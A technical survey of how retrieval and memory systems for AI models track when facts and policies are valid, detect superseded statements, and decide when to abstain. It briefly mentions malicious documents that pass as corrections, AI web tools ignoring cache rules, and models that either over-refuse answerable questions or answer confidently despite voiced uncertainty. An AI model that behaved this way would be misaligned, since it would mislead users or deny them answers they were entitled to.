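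Real archives have gaps, so Stuhlmann and colleagues deleted some versions and asked the system again when features had changed. With only 26% of the versions left, it named the exact version 19.6% of the time, down from 82.2%. But 85.0% of the time it correctly named the two surviving versions between which the change occurred. Clifford and colleagues proposed this kind of bounded date. An answer such as "The limit changed some time between the March and September versions" is less useful than an exact date, but still true.

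VersionRAG works with version numbers, so it cannot answer a question about the third quarter of 2023 unless something else converts that period into a version. A higher version number also does not always mean a newer text. The documentation for Python 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10 because the developers maintained both lines at once.

### Statutes on a given day

This approach suits legislation well because official publishers often keep dated versions of each act. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested VersionRAG on 355 dated versions of five amended British acts. It correctly answered 67.6% to 74.8% of the questions, about three times as many as plain search. Part of the remaining difficulty is that a program comparing two versions can easily miss an amendment, which may change only a few words in a very long text.

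A language model wrote these questions, and no lawyer reviewed them. Stuhlmann and colleagues also leave in-force dates to future work, so the test mainly measures whether a system finds the right edition of an act. Prior and colleagues went further in their tests of German law by keeping only provisions that were in force on the date of the facts. The two results support each other because in both, the gain came from removing the wrong versions before the model saw them.

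### Dates on the links of a graph

Some systems store facts instead of passages. A knowledge graph represents things such as companies and people as points, and the relations between them as links. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (Han, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads each chunk and extracts facts with four parts: two things, the relation between them, and a date. A company's revenues for 2021 and 2022 become two separate links, whereas a graph without dates would have two conflicting figures.

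The TG-RAG system also arranges dates in a hierarchy of years, quarters, months and days, and writes a summary for each. To answer a question, it identifies the relevant dates, gives links with other dates a score of zero, and retrieves the chunks that the remaining links came from. When new documents arrive, it only needs to rewrite the summaries for the new dates and the longer periods that contain them.

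Han and colleagues tested the system on 480 transcripts of quarterly results calls from 24 companies. It scored 59.9% for correct content, compared with 41.0% for the best of the other systems and 38.5% for plain search. After they added a year of new transcripts, its score on the old questions fell only to 58.7%. A model given the right evidence scored 90.2%, so finding the evidence was still the main weakness.

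A single date is enough for quarterly figures, because revenue for the first quarter of 2022 always belongs to that quarter. Rules, however, need an interval with a start and an end. If the link for the 2014 rail travel rule has only the date 2014, it would score zero for a question about December 2026, although the rule still applies.

This may be one reason TG-RAG did poorly when Stuhlmann and colleagues tested it on the British statutes. It scored between 13.2% and 32.2%, roughly the same as plain search. They used its standard settings and compared it with their own system, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

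Graphiti, Zep's open-source memory library for AI agents, stores both timelines on each link: when the fact began and ceased to hold, and when the system recorded and later retired it. In principle, these dates are enough to answer all three questions about the meal limit. When new information contradicts an old fact, the software can close the old interval instead of deleting the link. But a language model fills in the dates from conversations and documents, and a missing end date doesn't prove that the fact still holds, as with any other open interval.

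### Intervals as a score or as a filter

Xu also gives every passage a start and an end of validity, but uses them to adjust its rank instead of excluding it. In the simplest version, 60% of a passage's score comes from similarity and 40% from a time score. The time score is 0.05 if the reference date lies outside the interval. Inside the interval, it is

2^(−age/30 days)

Accuracy rose to 71.7% on questions about a past date, which similarity search almost always got wrong. However, Xu's test rules change every 40 to 90 days, and the formula as written would work badly for rules that last longer. Because it includes age, it brings back the fault of recency ranking that the interval was supposed to remove. A passage still in force drops below 0.05 once it is about 130 days old, and from then on it scores worse than one that has lapsed. The 60-day travel limit would have passed that point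 in November 2025.

A filter avoids this, since a passage either covers the reference date or does not. However, wrong dates cause more serious errors with a filter. If somebody enters 2027 instead of 2026 as the start of the €60 limit, a filter excludes the correct page, while a weighted score might still let it through. A filter seems the better choice for policies whose dates someone has checked. Where a model has guessed the dates, lowering a passage's rank or attaching a warning would be safer.

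### Documents without an end date

Most company documents state no end date, and many state no start date either, which is the main objection to all these methods. Missing end dates matter less when a company formally replaces a rule, because the notice of the new rule supplies the old one's end date, as the notice of the €60 limit did for the €50 limit. The index therefore needs a start date for each document and a way to recognise which document replaces which. No index can supply the end date of a rule that lapses without a record.

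There is encouraging but indirect evidence that language models could extract the start dates. Stuhlmann and colleagues compared a program that read version numbers from file names and headers with a language model that extracted the same details from the documents, and the system's accuracy differed by at most three percentage points. But a version number is usually a short label near the top of a page, while an effective date is harder to distinguish from the other dates in a text. Wrong dates noticeably lowered the score of Min and colleagues' timeline system.

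Extraction is least reliable for end dates because documents usually do not state them. The end-date field should accept "not stated" so that the model does not have to invent a date.

The alternative is to ask the documents' owners for the dates. The finance department knows when a new meal limit starts, and typing the date takes a few seconds. Owners usually can't give a true end date either, but they can commit to a review date. If that date passes without a review, the page is overdue for a check, though the rule may still be in force.

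People also record changes late. Snodgrass and Ahn describe a pay rise that took effect on 1 August 1983 but wasn't entered in the records until 1 December, and observe that many businesses process such updates in batches. During those four months, even a perfectly designed database would have given the old salary. Someone could later use the transaction time to explain the error, but recording it could not have prevented the error.

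For a few hundred formal policies, model extraction and owner review work well together. A model can propose an effective date and show the sentence it came from, and the page's owner can confirm or correct the date when publishing. Nobody will do this for thousands of chat messages and meeting notes. For most of those, the index can store the date of writing and mark the end date as unknown. If nobody has confirmed a page since 2023, the period in which it is known to be valid also ends in 2023, no matter how often the index copies it.

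## Recognising that one statement replaces another

An index can give the 30-day travel limit an end date only after a person or a program has recognised that the 60-day policy replaced it. *Supersession* is the replacement of one statement by a later one about the same matter. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of outdated memories in AI agents, says supersession occurs when a newer record becomes authoritative on the same question and the older one is no longer current. The older record does not change, and a citation of it is still accurate.

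Some notices name the text they replace, as the customs orders in TIDE normally do. Many company documents just state a new value, and software then has to work out how the new statement relates to the earlier one.

### Five ways two statements can be related

Suppose the 60-day policy covers all staff, and the index receives a second statement about the deadline for expenses.

| Relation | Second statement | What happens to the 60-day limit |
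|---|---|---|
| Supersession | "From 1 January 2027 the limit is 45 days." | It holds until 31 December 2026 |
| Correction of an error | "The policy has a misprint. The limit was always 90 days." | It never held |
| Exception | "The 60-day limit does not apply to staff on parental leave." | It holds for everyone else |
| Narrower scope | "Staff in Germany have 30 days." | It holds outside Germany |
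| Contradiction | "All staff have 30 days", on an undated page | Nobody can tell from the two pages |

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true for the same person on the same date. The 60-day and 45-day limits no longer conflict once each is given the dates when it applies. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against treating replacement, correction and coexistence the same way by always preferring the newest statement.

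An employee asking about today's limit needs only the new number, but an auditor also needs to know whether it replaces the old one or corrects it. If it is a replacement, 60 days is still the right limit for last year's claims, whereas a correction means it was wrong last year too. Logicians draw a similar distinction, which Katsuno and Mendelzon made well known in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (online 2009). An *update* responds to a change in the world, while a *revision* improves the description of a world that has stayed the same. In a database with valid and transaction time, an update gives the old value an end date, while a revision removes it from valid time and leaves it only in the record's history.

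### A German rule beside a global one

Suppose the German office publishes its 30-day rule on 1 March 2026, eight months after the global policy took effect. The page is newer, covers the same subject and gives a different number. A program that treats it as a replacement for the global policy will retire the 60-day limit and tell an employee in Canada that they have 30 days.

One way to catch this error is to look for someone the old statement covers but the new one does not. The global policy covers the employee in Canada and the German page does not, so the German page cannot have completely replaced the policy.

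Both pages seem to apply to an employee in Germany, so the assistant needs a rule for which one takes precedence. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing enterprise AI systems, ranks more specific policies above broader ones when both have the same kind of effect. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, adds the condition that a contract's own transport policy overrides the ordinary one only if the case at hand triggers it.

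Precedence differs from supersession because it can end without a new rule. If the German office withdraws its page in 2027, the 60-day limit applies in Germany again. Software that had deleted the global policy for German staff would then have no rule to apply. The more specific rule also doesn't always take precedence, since a later global policy may explicitly replace all local ones.

### Judging real policies

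*Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that finds conflicting sections in police policies. It treats two rules as conflicting if an officer who obeyed one would breach the other in the same situation. For example, deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for the same report conflict. A rule that officers must handcuff all prisoners does not conflict with one that exempts children of 12 and under "unless they pose a threat", because the second is written as an exception.

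The test used 302 pairs of sections from one department, 26 of which conflicted. The system recognised 23 of the 26 conflicts when given both sections, and 16 when it had to find the matching section itself. Some conflicting rules have few words in common. For example, one policy forbids narcotics officers to wear uniform off duty, and another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs. A similarity search starting from either rule did not return the other among its 20 nearest matches.

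The system correctly flagged 23 conflicts, but it also flagged 34 cases that were not conflicts. Baker and colleagues estimate that if real conflicts were ten times rarer, only about 6% of the flags would be right. Language models wrote most of the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. These results are good enough to give a reviewer a list to work through, but a program that retired a policy after every flag would retire many that were still valid.

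Even a correct flag doesn't show which rule is in force. The department has one section that requires a two-hour refresher course every year and another that requires four hours, and either could be the newer rule.

*MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, applies more checks before it retires a statement. It considers a pair of statements only if their texts are very similar and a simple word-based detector finds signs of conflict. A language model then judges whether the newer statement directly replaces the older one, whether the order in time is right, and whether both could be true. The system marks the old statement as retired without deleting it, so a mistake can be undone.

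### MemStrata's rule

A simpler approach compares statements part by part. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Neeraj Yadav, June 2026) describes the rule used by MemStrata, a memory system sold by Yadav's company. The rule does not use similarity scores because, on 98 labelled pairs, no similarity threshold identified repeated facts with more than 67% precision.

Suppose the system has stored "The session timeout is 1800 seconds" and then receives "The session timeout is 3600 seconds".

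1. It drops the new sentence if it repeats a stored one word for word.
2. A language model splits the sentence into a subject ("the session timeout"), a relation ("is") and a value ("3600 seconds"). If the sentence does not contain exactly one changeable value, a different procedure handles it.
3. The system looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation.
4. If there is none, it stores a new entry. If there is one with the same value, it counts the sentence as a repeat.
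5. If the value differs, it ends the old entry's validity interval, links the entry to its successor and starts a new one.
6. Searches return only current entries, in the words of the original sentence.

Steps 3 to 5 need no language model, so the same input always gives the same result. But they depend on the model in step 2 producing the same subject each time. For example, if the model shortens the subject of the German page from "the expenses deadline for staff in Germany" to "the expenses deadline", the German rule wrongly replaces the global one.

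Yadav tested the system on 90 invented changes, each written as two sentences that differ only in the value. The prompt required an answer, and the table shows how often the system gave the old value.

| Kind of change (number) | Ordinary retrieval | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|
| Function names and similar (30) | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values (20) | 35% | 0% |
| Addresses and parameters of web services (20) | 35% | 0% |
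| Software versions (20) | 15% | 0% |

Yadav suggests that ordinary retrieval did better on versions because the model guessed that a higher number is newer.

Only the order of arrival showed which value was current, and ordinary retrieval did not have that information. The comparison is therefore better evidence that knowing the order helps than that this particular rule does. Independent results support this. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) tested memory systems on streams of facts in which later values override earlier ones. On the shortest stream, plain retrieval answered 71% of simple questions correctly. When the researchers numbered the facts by arrival and sorted them, it answered 94%, compared with 95% for their own much more elaborate system. Their system was clearly better only on questions that chain several facts together, at 41% against 14%. *TEPA* (2026) also found that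 keeping only the last value for each key did as well as its full method on simple questions of this kind.

MemStrata did worse than retrieval on a set of changes embedded in free prose. Its extractor handled only about 44% of the changes cleanly, and the system answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for retrieval with a reranker. Yadav left this set out of the main results on the grounds that it tests extraction rather than the rule. Most of a company's documents are prose, though, so it would need both to work.

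### 130 changes from real software

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories*, took 707 bug reports with their fixes from a public collection. A language model looked for fixes that changed a single value and, for each, wrote one sentence stating the old value and another stating the new one. The test kept only the 130 pairs in which MemStrata's own extractor gave both sentences the same subject and relation.

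Yadav argues that the selection is fair because ordinary retrieval fails on the same pairs. However, the selection removed exactly the cases where MemStrata's extraction would have failed, without doing the same for retrieval. The work also exposed a bug in how the system compared values. It ignored capitals and punctuation, so it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repeat and kept the old value.

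In *When Old Facts Return* (October 2026), Yadav used the same 130 pairs for a harder test. The system stored all the old statements, then all the new ones. In a second condition, it then received the old statements again, word for word, as if an agent had opened an outdated file. The correct answer was still the new value.

| Method | Correct, ordinary change | Old value, ordinary change | Correct, after re-read | Old value, after re-read |
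|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.5% | 36.1% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Everything sorted by recency | 50.8% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 73.9% |
| MemStrata | 98.5% | 0% | 10.8% | 88.5% |
| MemStrata with guard | not tested | not tested | 97.7% | 0.8% |

Without the guard, MemStrata treated each old statement it re-read as a new change and restored the old value, so it performed far worse than ordinary retrieval. Its first step should have dropped these exact repeats. The study doesn't explain why it didn't, but that step may compare them only with statements that are still current.

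Sorting everything by recency seems to avoid old values well after an ordinary change, but the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. The newest statements were mostly about other settings, and they probably pushed out the one the question was about.

Once the system has retired a value for a given subject and relation, the guard prevents it from becoming current again just because the system re-reads it. This fixed the re-read cases, but it would miss a real reversion, in which somebody deliberately restores the old value. The test contained no reversions. Yadav also added the guard after seeing the failure and tried it on the same cases.

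A three-billion-parameter language model judged the answers of a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family. A judge that small makes mistakes, and related models may share them. But the fall to 10.8% is too large for these mistakes to explain, because the share of old values, measured separately by text matching, rose to 88.5%. The gap between 98.5% and 97.7% is a single question, which is too small to be meaningful. Yadav did not keep the individual answers, so nobody can rejudge them.

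Re-reads are probably common in companies, since forwarded emails, copied files and wiki migrations can all put an old value after a new one.

### Why A, B, A has two right answers

Suppose a system records the session timeout as 1800 seconds on Monday, 3600 on Tuesday and 1800 again on Wednesday. At least two different sequences of events could have produced this record.

- *Re-read.* Engineers raised the timeout on Tuesday. On Wednesday an agent opened an old setup guide that still gives 1800. The current value is 3600.
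- *Reversion.* Engineers raised the timeout on Tuesday, ran into problems and restored the old setting on Wednesday. The current value is 1800.

*When Old Facts Return* proves that no deterministic rule can get both histories right if its only input is the setting, the values and their order. That input is the same in both histories (1800, 3600, 1800), so the rule gives the same output for both. Because the right answers differ, the rule is wrong in at least one.

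Choosing at random does not help much. If a rule answers 1800 with probability *p*, it answers 3600 with probability at most 1 − *p*, so in one of the two histories it is right no more than half the time. A more capable language model has the same limit, because the missing information is not in its input. A system can reply that the value is uncertain, but this only avoids a wrong answer and does not provide the right one.

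Knowing how often values return would at least help in choosing a default. If nine out of ten reappearances are re-reads, the guard gets one in ten wrong, while the unguarded rule gets nine in ten wrong. The guard looks sensible for travel policies, which seldom return to an earlier version. It looks worse for software settings that engineers often roll back, or for opening hours that alternate between summer and winter. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) reviewed how agent-memory systems handle outdated facts and found that most assume an outdated fact stays outdated. A few allow a fact to become current again but don't specify what would trigger the change.

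### Evidence that would settle it

A record of the change would show which of the two histories is correct, and so would reading the live setting. For the timeout, a version-control entry might show that an engineer set the value back to 1800 on Wednesday. If the third observation came from a file last edited before Tuesday, it was a re-read. A later edit would not prove that the timeout had changed, since somebody may have only corrected a typo in the old guide.

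For a policy, the equivalent is a notice from Finance that the 30-day limit applies again from a stated date. The software has to verify where such a notice came from. Yadav points out that it could otherwise treat an obsolete or malicious document as current because the document's own text calls it a correction.

A retraction can be harder to handle than a reversion because it may not repeat the old value. In an example from Qin and Lu, a client's budget is $30,000, then a message raises it to $50,000, and a week later the client says the increase was a mistake. The last message doesn't mention $30,000, so the system has to identify which value the $50,000 replaced.

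Qin and Lu tested this with 140 invented cases about the location of an object. Their system, which links each value to its predecessor, restored the right location every time, while a version that deleted replaced values never did. Graphiti, the memory library that stores validity intervals, still had the old location in every case but never restored it, because it had no operation for reopening a closed interval. A system therefore needs to keep old values and also have a way to restore them.

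The same system can mark a value as contested. When two reports gave different locations and nothing showed which was right, it recorded both and flagged the conflict until a later check settled it. A store that keeps only the last value would have returned one of them without warning.

### Separate views for current and past values

Retired values can cause errors even when the system has classified them correctly. In another test on the 130 pairs, Yadav gave the model either the current value alone ("the timeout is 3600") or the current value with its history ("the timeout was 1800; it is now 3600"), and asked only about the current value. Adding the history raised the share of answers giving the old value from 0.8% to 14.6% and lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 84.6%.

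This was a seven-billion-parameter model, and larger ones may be much less prone to the error, since they handled stated end dates far better in the tests of stale-document poisoning. Still, an old value can't confuse any model if it isn't in the prompt, so it makes sense to leave it out unless it is needed to answer the question.

The auditor's question does need the earlier value. A system can keep one view of current values and another of the full history, and choose between them based on the date the question refers to. How it presents the history also matters. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested memory systems on questions about earlier values in simulated personal histories. A system that mentioned the old value in the text of the current entry answered 79 of 81 questions correctly, while one that listed each version separately answered 72 correctly.

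A system can also misjudge whether a question needs only the latest statement or the earlier ones too. Qin and Lu had a program remove superseded messages before a model answered 500 questions about long chat histories. Removing them every time lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%, largely because of questions such as how many films a user had watched. The program treated each new film as a replacement for the last one, but the answer required all of them. When a larger model first decided from the question whether to remove anything, accuracy was 51.8%, and outdated answers to questions about changed facts fell from 27.4% to 17.7%.

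### Changes that do not fit the rule

The 130 pairs are 18% of the 707 software fixes. A language model classified most of the other 577 as changes to a program's logic. That breakdown is unreliable, because Yadav agreed with 32 of the 82 labels in a spot check.

Company policies vary in the same way. A new travel policy might replace a manager's signature with a two-stage approval for trips over a certain cost, a change that no single value captures. In such cases the software can mark any stored summary of the old policy as outdated and fetch the current page. Yadav tried this on 40 artificial changes to program code. The model answered none of the questions correctly from the outdated summary and 39 correctly from the current code. Yadav supplied the right code directly, so the test doesn't show whether a system would notice the change.

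Replacements are hard to recognise in ordinary language, even for single values, because people refer to the same thing in different ways. When Qin and Lu applied their rule to natural conversations, a 35-billion-parameter model extracted 20,141 facts and filed them under 18,050 different subjects. Most facts therefore had no earlier entry to replace, and the system still treated many old values as current. With a smaller extraction model, the system gave outdated answers to 33% of questions about changed facts, compared with 24% for plain retrieval.

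Filing facts too broadly causes the opposite error. One system that Spencer tested stored a user's permanent allergy under "health state". When the user later mentioned having a cold, the system replaced the allergy with the cold.

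## When an assistant should decline to answer

Even a well-kept index may not show whether a rule holds today. Finance could have changed the 60-day travel limit last week without writing it down. An assistant can give the limit it retrieved, give it with a date, or *abstain*, which means withholding a substantive answer because the evidence does not settle the question.

### Verifying that a rule is current

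Verifying recency means finding evidence that a statement holds on the reference date. The best source is the system of record, where the company keeps the value it actually applies. For the travel limit, this is probably the expenses software, which rejects late claims. Opening the live wiki page is a weaker check, because Finance may never have updated it.

A dated confirmation from the page's owner also counts as evidence. If a finance manager confirmed the limit on 11 September 2026, that establishes the limit for that day, but the evidence gets weaker every day afterwards.

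When a document states the start and end dates of its validity, an assistant can use it to answer a question about that period without another check. For example, a price list valid from 1 January to 31 December 2026 is enough to answer a question about 10 December 2026, unless someone withdrew it early. A document with no end date still needs to be checked. Questions about the past are often easier because later policy changes don't affect the answer. An auditor can work out the limit that applied in October 2023 from the 2023 policy and the start date of its successor.

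A recent sync or edit verifies nothing, since neither requires anyone to have looked at the rule.

### Six possible replies

Suppose an employee asks about the travel limit on 10 December 2026, and the latest evidence is the confirmation of 11 September.

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "You have 60 days." |
| Dated answer | "Finance confirmed a limit of 60 days on 11 September 2026. I found nothing later." |
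| Hedge | "It's probably 60 days, but this may have changed." |
| Clarifying question | "Which country do you work in?" |
| Referral | "The expenses office can confirm the limit." |
| Abstention | "I can't establish the current limit." |

The dated answer is true even if the limit changed in October, and the employee can judge whether three months is too long. The hedge would fit almost any policy and gives the employee nothing to check. A clarifying question helps only when the employee has the missing information, such as which country they work in. Employees don't know whether Finance has changed a rule. Adding a referral makes either a dated answer or an abstention more useful.

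Researchers don't always separate declining to answer from giving a hedged answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, even when it also gives an answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) records abstentions and attempted answers separately. In one experiment that altered models' internal activations to push them towards abstaining, Qwen 3.5 abstained 88% of the time, but in 60% of all cases it also tried to answer. An abstention rate can therefore consist largely of hedged answers.

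### How sure an assistant has to be

Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer −*c* and silence 0. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score of answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Answering has a positive expected value when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is right and *c* is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit from a right one. If the harm equals the benefit, *c* is 1 and the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%.

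Suppose a policy changes at random about once a year, and its owner confirmed it 90 days ago. Under the random-change model, the probability that it still holds is e^(−90/365), or about 0.78. This is above the threshold of 0.5 for *c* = 1, so the assistant can answer, but it is below the threshold of 0.8 for *c* = 4, so the assistant should decline. The probability falls to the threshold 365 × ln(1 + 1/*c*) days after the last confirmation, which is the longest acceptable gap.

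| Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | Threshold | Longest time since confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 253 days |
| 4 | 0.80 | 81 days |
| 9 | 0.90 | 38 days |
| 19 | 0.95 | 18 days |

The harm from an outdated answer depends on the direction of the change as well as the subject. If an assistant tells an employee that the deadline for claiming expenses is 30 days when it is now 60, the employee only files earlier than necessary. If it says 60 days after Finance has cut the deadline to 45, the employee may file too late and lose the money.

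The calculation assumes that the owner's confirmation was correct and that the assistant found and read the right page. If the assistant misreads one page in twenty, the result falls from 0.78 to 0.74. The calculation also treats every change to the policy as a change to the limit, which makes the result too low, since Finance might revise only the section on hotels.

The least realistic assumption is that policies change at a constant rate. If a company changes its policies mostly on 1 January, a policy confirmed in September is nearly as likely to be current on 10 December as it was the day after the confirmation, but much less likely to be current on 2 January.

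The calculation also ignores the fact that the assistant found no notice of a change. Suppose, with an invented figure, that notices of 80% of changes reach the index. The probability that the policy still holds is then

0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

which is enough even when *c* is 4. A company whose staff reliably announce changes can let its assistant answer much more often.

### The web's "must-revalidate" rule

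A similar rule applies to web caches, which store copies of pages to save time. A server can send a page with the instruction "max-age=3600, must-revalidate", which lets a cache reuse its copy for 3,600 seconds (one hour). After that, the cache must check with the server before using the copy again. If it cannot reach the server, the HTTP standard requires it to return an error. Without "must-revalidate", a disconnected cache may be allowed to serve the expired copy. The standard reserves "must-revalidate" for cases where an unchecked copy could do real harm, such as a financial transaction that silently fails to go through.

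A company could give its policies expiry times in the same way. With the figures above and *c* at 4, a confirmation would last 81 days. After that, the assistant would have to check that the policy was still current before answering. If it couldn't, it would refer the employee to the policy's owner.

The comparison is limited because a wiki is not the authority on the travel limit in the way that a web server is the authority on its own page. The assistant therefore has to check with the system of record or with the owner, who may take a day to reply.

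AI services that search the public web often ignore websites' instructions about reusing stored pages. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put up test pages, asked AI services about them and recorded every request that reached their servers. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused stored copies of pages marked "no-cache", which requires a check before every reuse. When these services returned to a page, they always downloaded the whole page again without first checking whether their copy was still current. On public sites that set a time limit for reuse, 76% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy older than the limit allowed.

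Google's service was almost always current in the same study, so reusing stored pages for a long time is a choice rather than a technical necessity. None of these tests involved a company's internal assistant. But a developer who gives an office assistant one of these web tools, for example to look up a government mileage rate, should not assume that it returns the current version of a page.

### A decision procedure

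The following steps combine safeguards that researchers have mostly tested separately.

1. *Find the reference date.* Convert "now" or "before the last change" into a date or a position in the sequence of versions.
2. *Test applicability.* Remove statements whose validity interval excludes the reference date. Keep those without an end date, but treat them as unconfirmed.
3. *Fetch the live source.* For a question about the present, read the system of record. If that is impossible, open the live page and look for the owner's latest confirmation.
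4. *Resolve conflicts.* Determine whether the remaining statements cover different people, or whether one replaces or corrects another.
5. *Answer, date or decline.* Estimate the chance of being right and compare it with the threshold for this kind of question.

The opening steps need only a few lines of instructions. A test prompt in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) names a year, tells the model to read "current" and "latest" as referring to that year, and asks for the latest value that still holds. The travel policy changed in July, so a prompt about it would need a more specific date than a year. The paper's prompt also asks for only the final answer, which makes marking easier but prevents the model from saying what date its answer applies to.

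Access to live sources often fails to prevent outdated answers because the model never opens them. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) asked models about facts that had changed since their training. The models often answered from the short extracts on the results page without opening the source, and these answers were more often outdated. This is a correlation, and the questions on which models skipped the source may have differed in other ways. Even so, a developer can easily require the assistant to open the source before it answers.

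A successful fetch does not guarantee a current answer. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, about 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers were still outdated after its software had downloaded the updated page. Anthropic's tool reports when it retrieved each page, so an assistant could include that time in its answer. However, the tool kept reporting that a page was broken for up to about 11 hours after the researchers had repaired it. An assistant with this fault would decline questions that it could answer.

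Once the system has identified a statement as obsolete, it should remove that statement before the model writes its answer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing an unrelated statement in the prompt with an obsolete one made some correct answers wrong, even though the latest statement was also in the prompt. In every one of these errors, the model gave the old value. Removing obsolete statements will not resolve every conflict. When an old value reappears, as the session timeout did, the assistant needs a record of the change.

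In the travel example, the reference date is 10 December 2026 and the 2023 policy is excluded. The live page gives a 60-day limit. If the assistant has no access to the expenses software, its best evidence is the 90-day-old confirmation. It can reasonably give a plain answer to an employee who returned from a trip yesterday, because they will probably file well before any likely limit. If an employee has a €5,000 claim on day 58, the assistant should give the date of the confirmation and refer them to the expenses office.

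### Training a model to reply "No Answer"

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to teach small models when to decline to answer, using TimeQA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles and questions about specific periods. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o answered Pierre Fabre, but in the dataset that marriage begins in 1968, so the correct reply is "No Answer".

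The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first learned to imitate worked solutions written by OpenAI's o1, a process called supervised fine-tuning. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote four answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. Answers in the required format earned an extra 0.5 points.

| Model's reply | The question has an answer | The question has no answer |
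|---|---|---|
| An answer | Word overlap with the right answer (0 to 1), plus 1 for an exact match | 0 |
| "No Answer" | 0 | 1 |

This reward favours guessing. An exact answer earns 2, a correct "No Answer" earns 1, and a wrong answer loses nothing. If the model can give the exact answer whenever one exists, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance that one exists exceeds one in three. The reward also gives partial credit for word overlap. If the right answer is "60 days", the outdated "30 days" earns 0.5 because it shares one of the two words, whereas "No Answer" earns nothing.

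The trained model gave exactly the right reply to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 40.0% and 30.0%, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than the trained model, at 44.1% and 37.1%.

These figures combine answering with abstaining, and the results for abstention alone are less encouraging. Supervised fine-tuning made the model overconfident. It declined fewer answerable questions than the untrained model did, but it also answered more unanswerable ones. On the easier set, reinforcement learning raised the recognition rate for unanswerable questions by 20% over supervised fine-tuning. On the harder set, the model avoided abstaining and answered many more of the unanswerable questions.

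Even on the easier set, the model declined only 123 of 322 unanswerable questions. It also declined 228 questions that had an answer, so about two thirds of its abstentions were mistakes. In the original training data, 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model learned to decline every question.

The ability did not carry over to other material. On 3,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, most of them unrelated to time, the untrained model recognised 1,266 of the 1,531 unanswerable ones, though it also declined 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it recognised only 11 of the unanswerable ones. A company that trains a model to abstain on questions about dates should therefore check that it still abstains on unanswerable questions about other subjects. The reinforcement learning used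 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models may keep the skill better.

### Outdated information in AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Its items on outdated information include questions from FreshQA whose answers changed between its 28 October and 18 December 2024 versions. The models had no search tool and had finished training before the changes, so the correct behaviour was to recognise that their knowledge might be out of date. These questions test a model's caution about its training data, but not whether it would notice that a retrieved policy has lapsed.

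Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 95% of the outdated-information items where it should have, and on 74% of those in a smaller subset meant for quick tests. These scores are hard to interpret because the judge model accepted approximate answers with a disclaimer about the training cut-off, so a model that added this disclaimer to every reply would do well on these items.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length before answering with the models they were built from. Across all datasets, one reasoning model abstained on 46% of unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for its original model, and the other abstained on 43%, compared with 71%. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

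Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have shown a similar pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions that a robot could not or should not carry out as stated. GPT 5.4 abstained less when it was set to reason more, and model size made little difference. Across six models, the abstention rate was only 2.6% when an instruction could refer to more than one object, which is where a clarifying question would help most. Robot instructions differ greatly from expenses policies, so this is weak evidence about office assistants.

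In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient made them abstain more often without causing many more needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty.

### Why "sufficient context" does not mean current context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, examines whether retrieved passages contain enough information to answer a question. It counts the context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a wrong one, so that software can apply the test without knowing the right answer.

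By this definition, the 2023 travel policy is sufficient context for a question about today's limit. If the search also returns the 60-day policy, the context is contradictory, so it counts as insufficient unless something in it shows which policy applies. A sufficiency check can therefore catch a missing answer or an unresolved conflict, but an outdated page will usually pass if it is the only one retrieved.

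The study also shows that retrieval can make models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is intended, since the documents supply answers. But on 52 questions where people had judged the context insufficient, Gemini declined half and answered 40% incorrectly, while GPT-4o declined 62% and answered 15% incorrectly.

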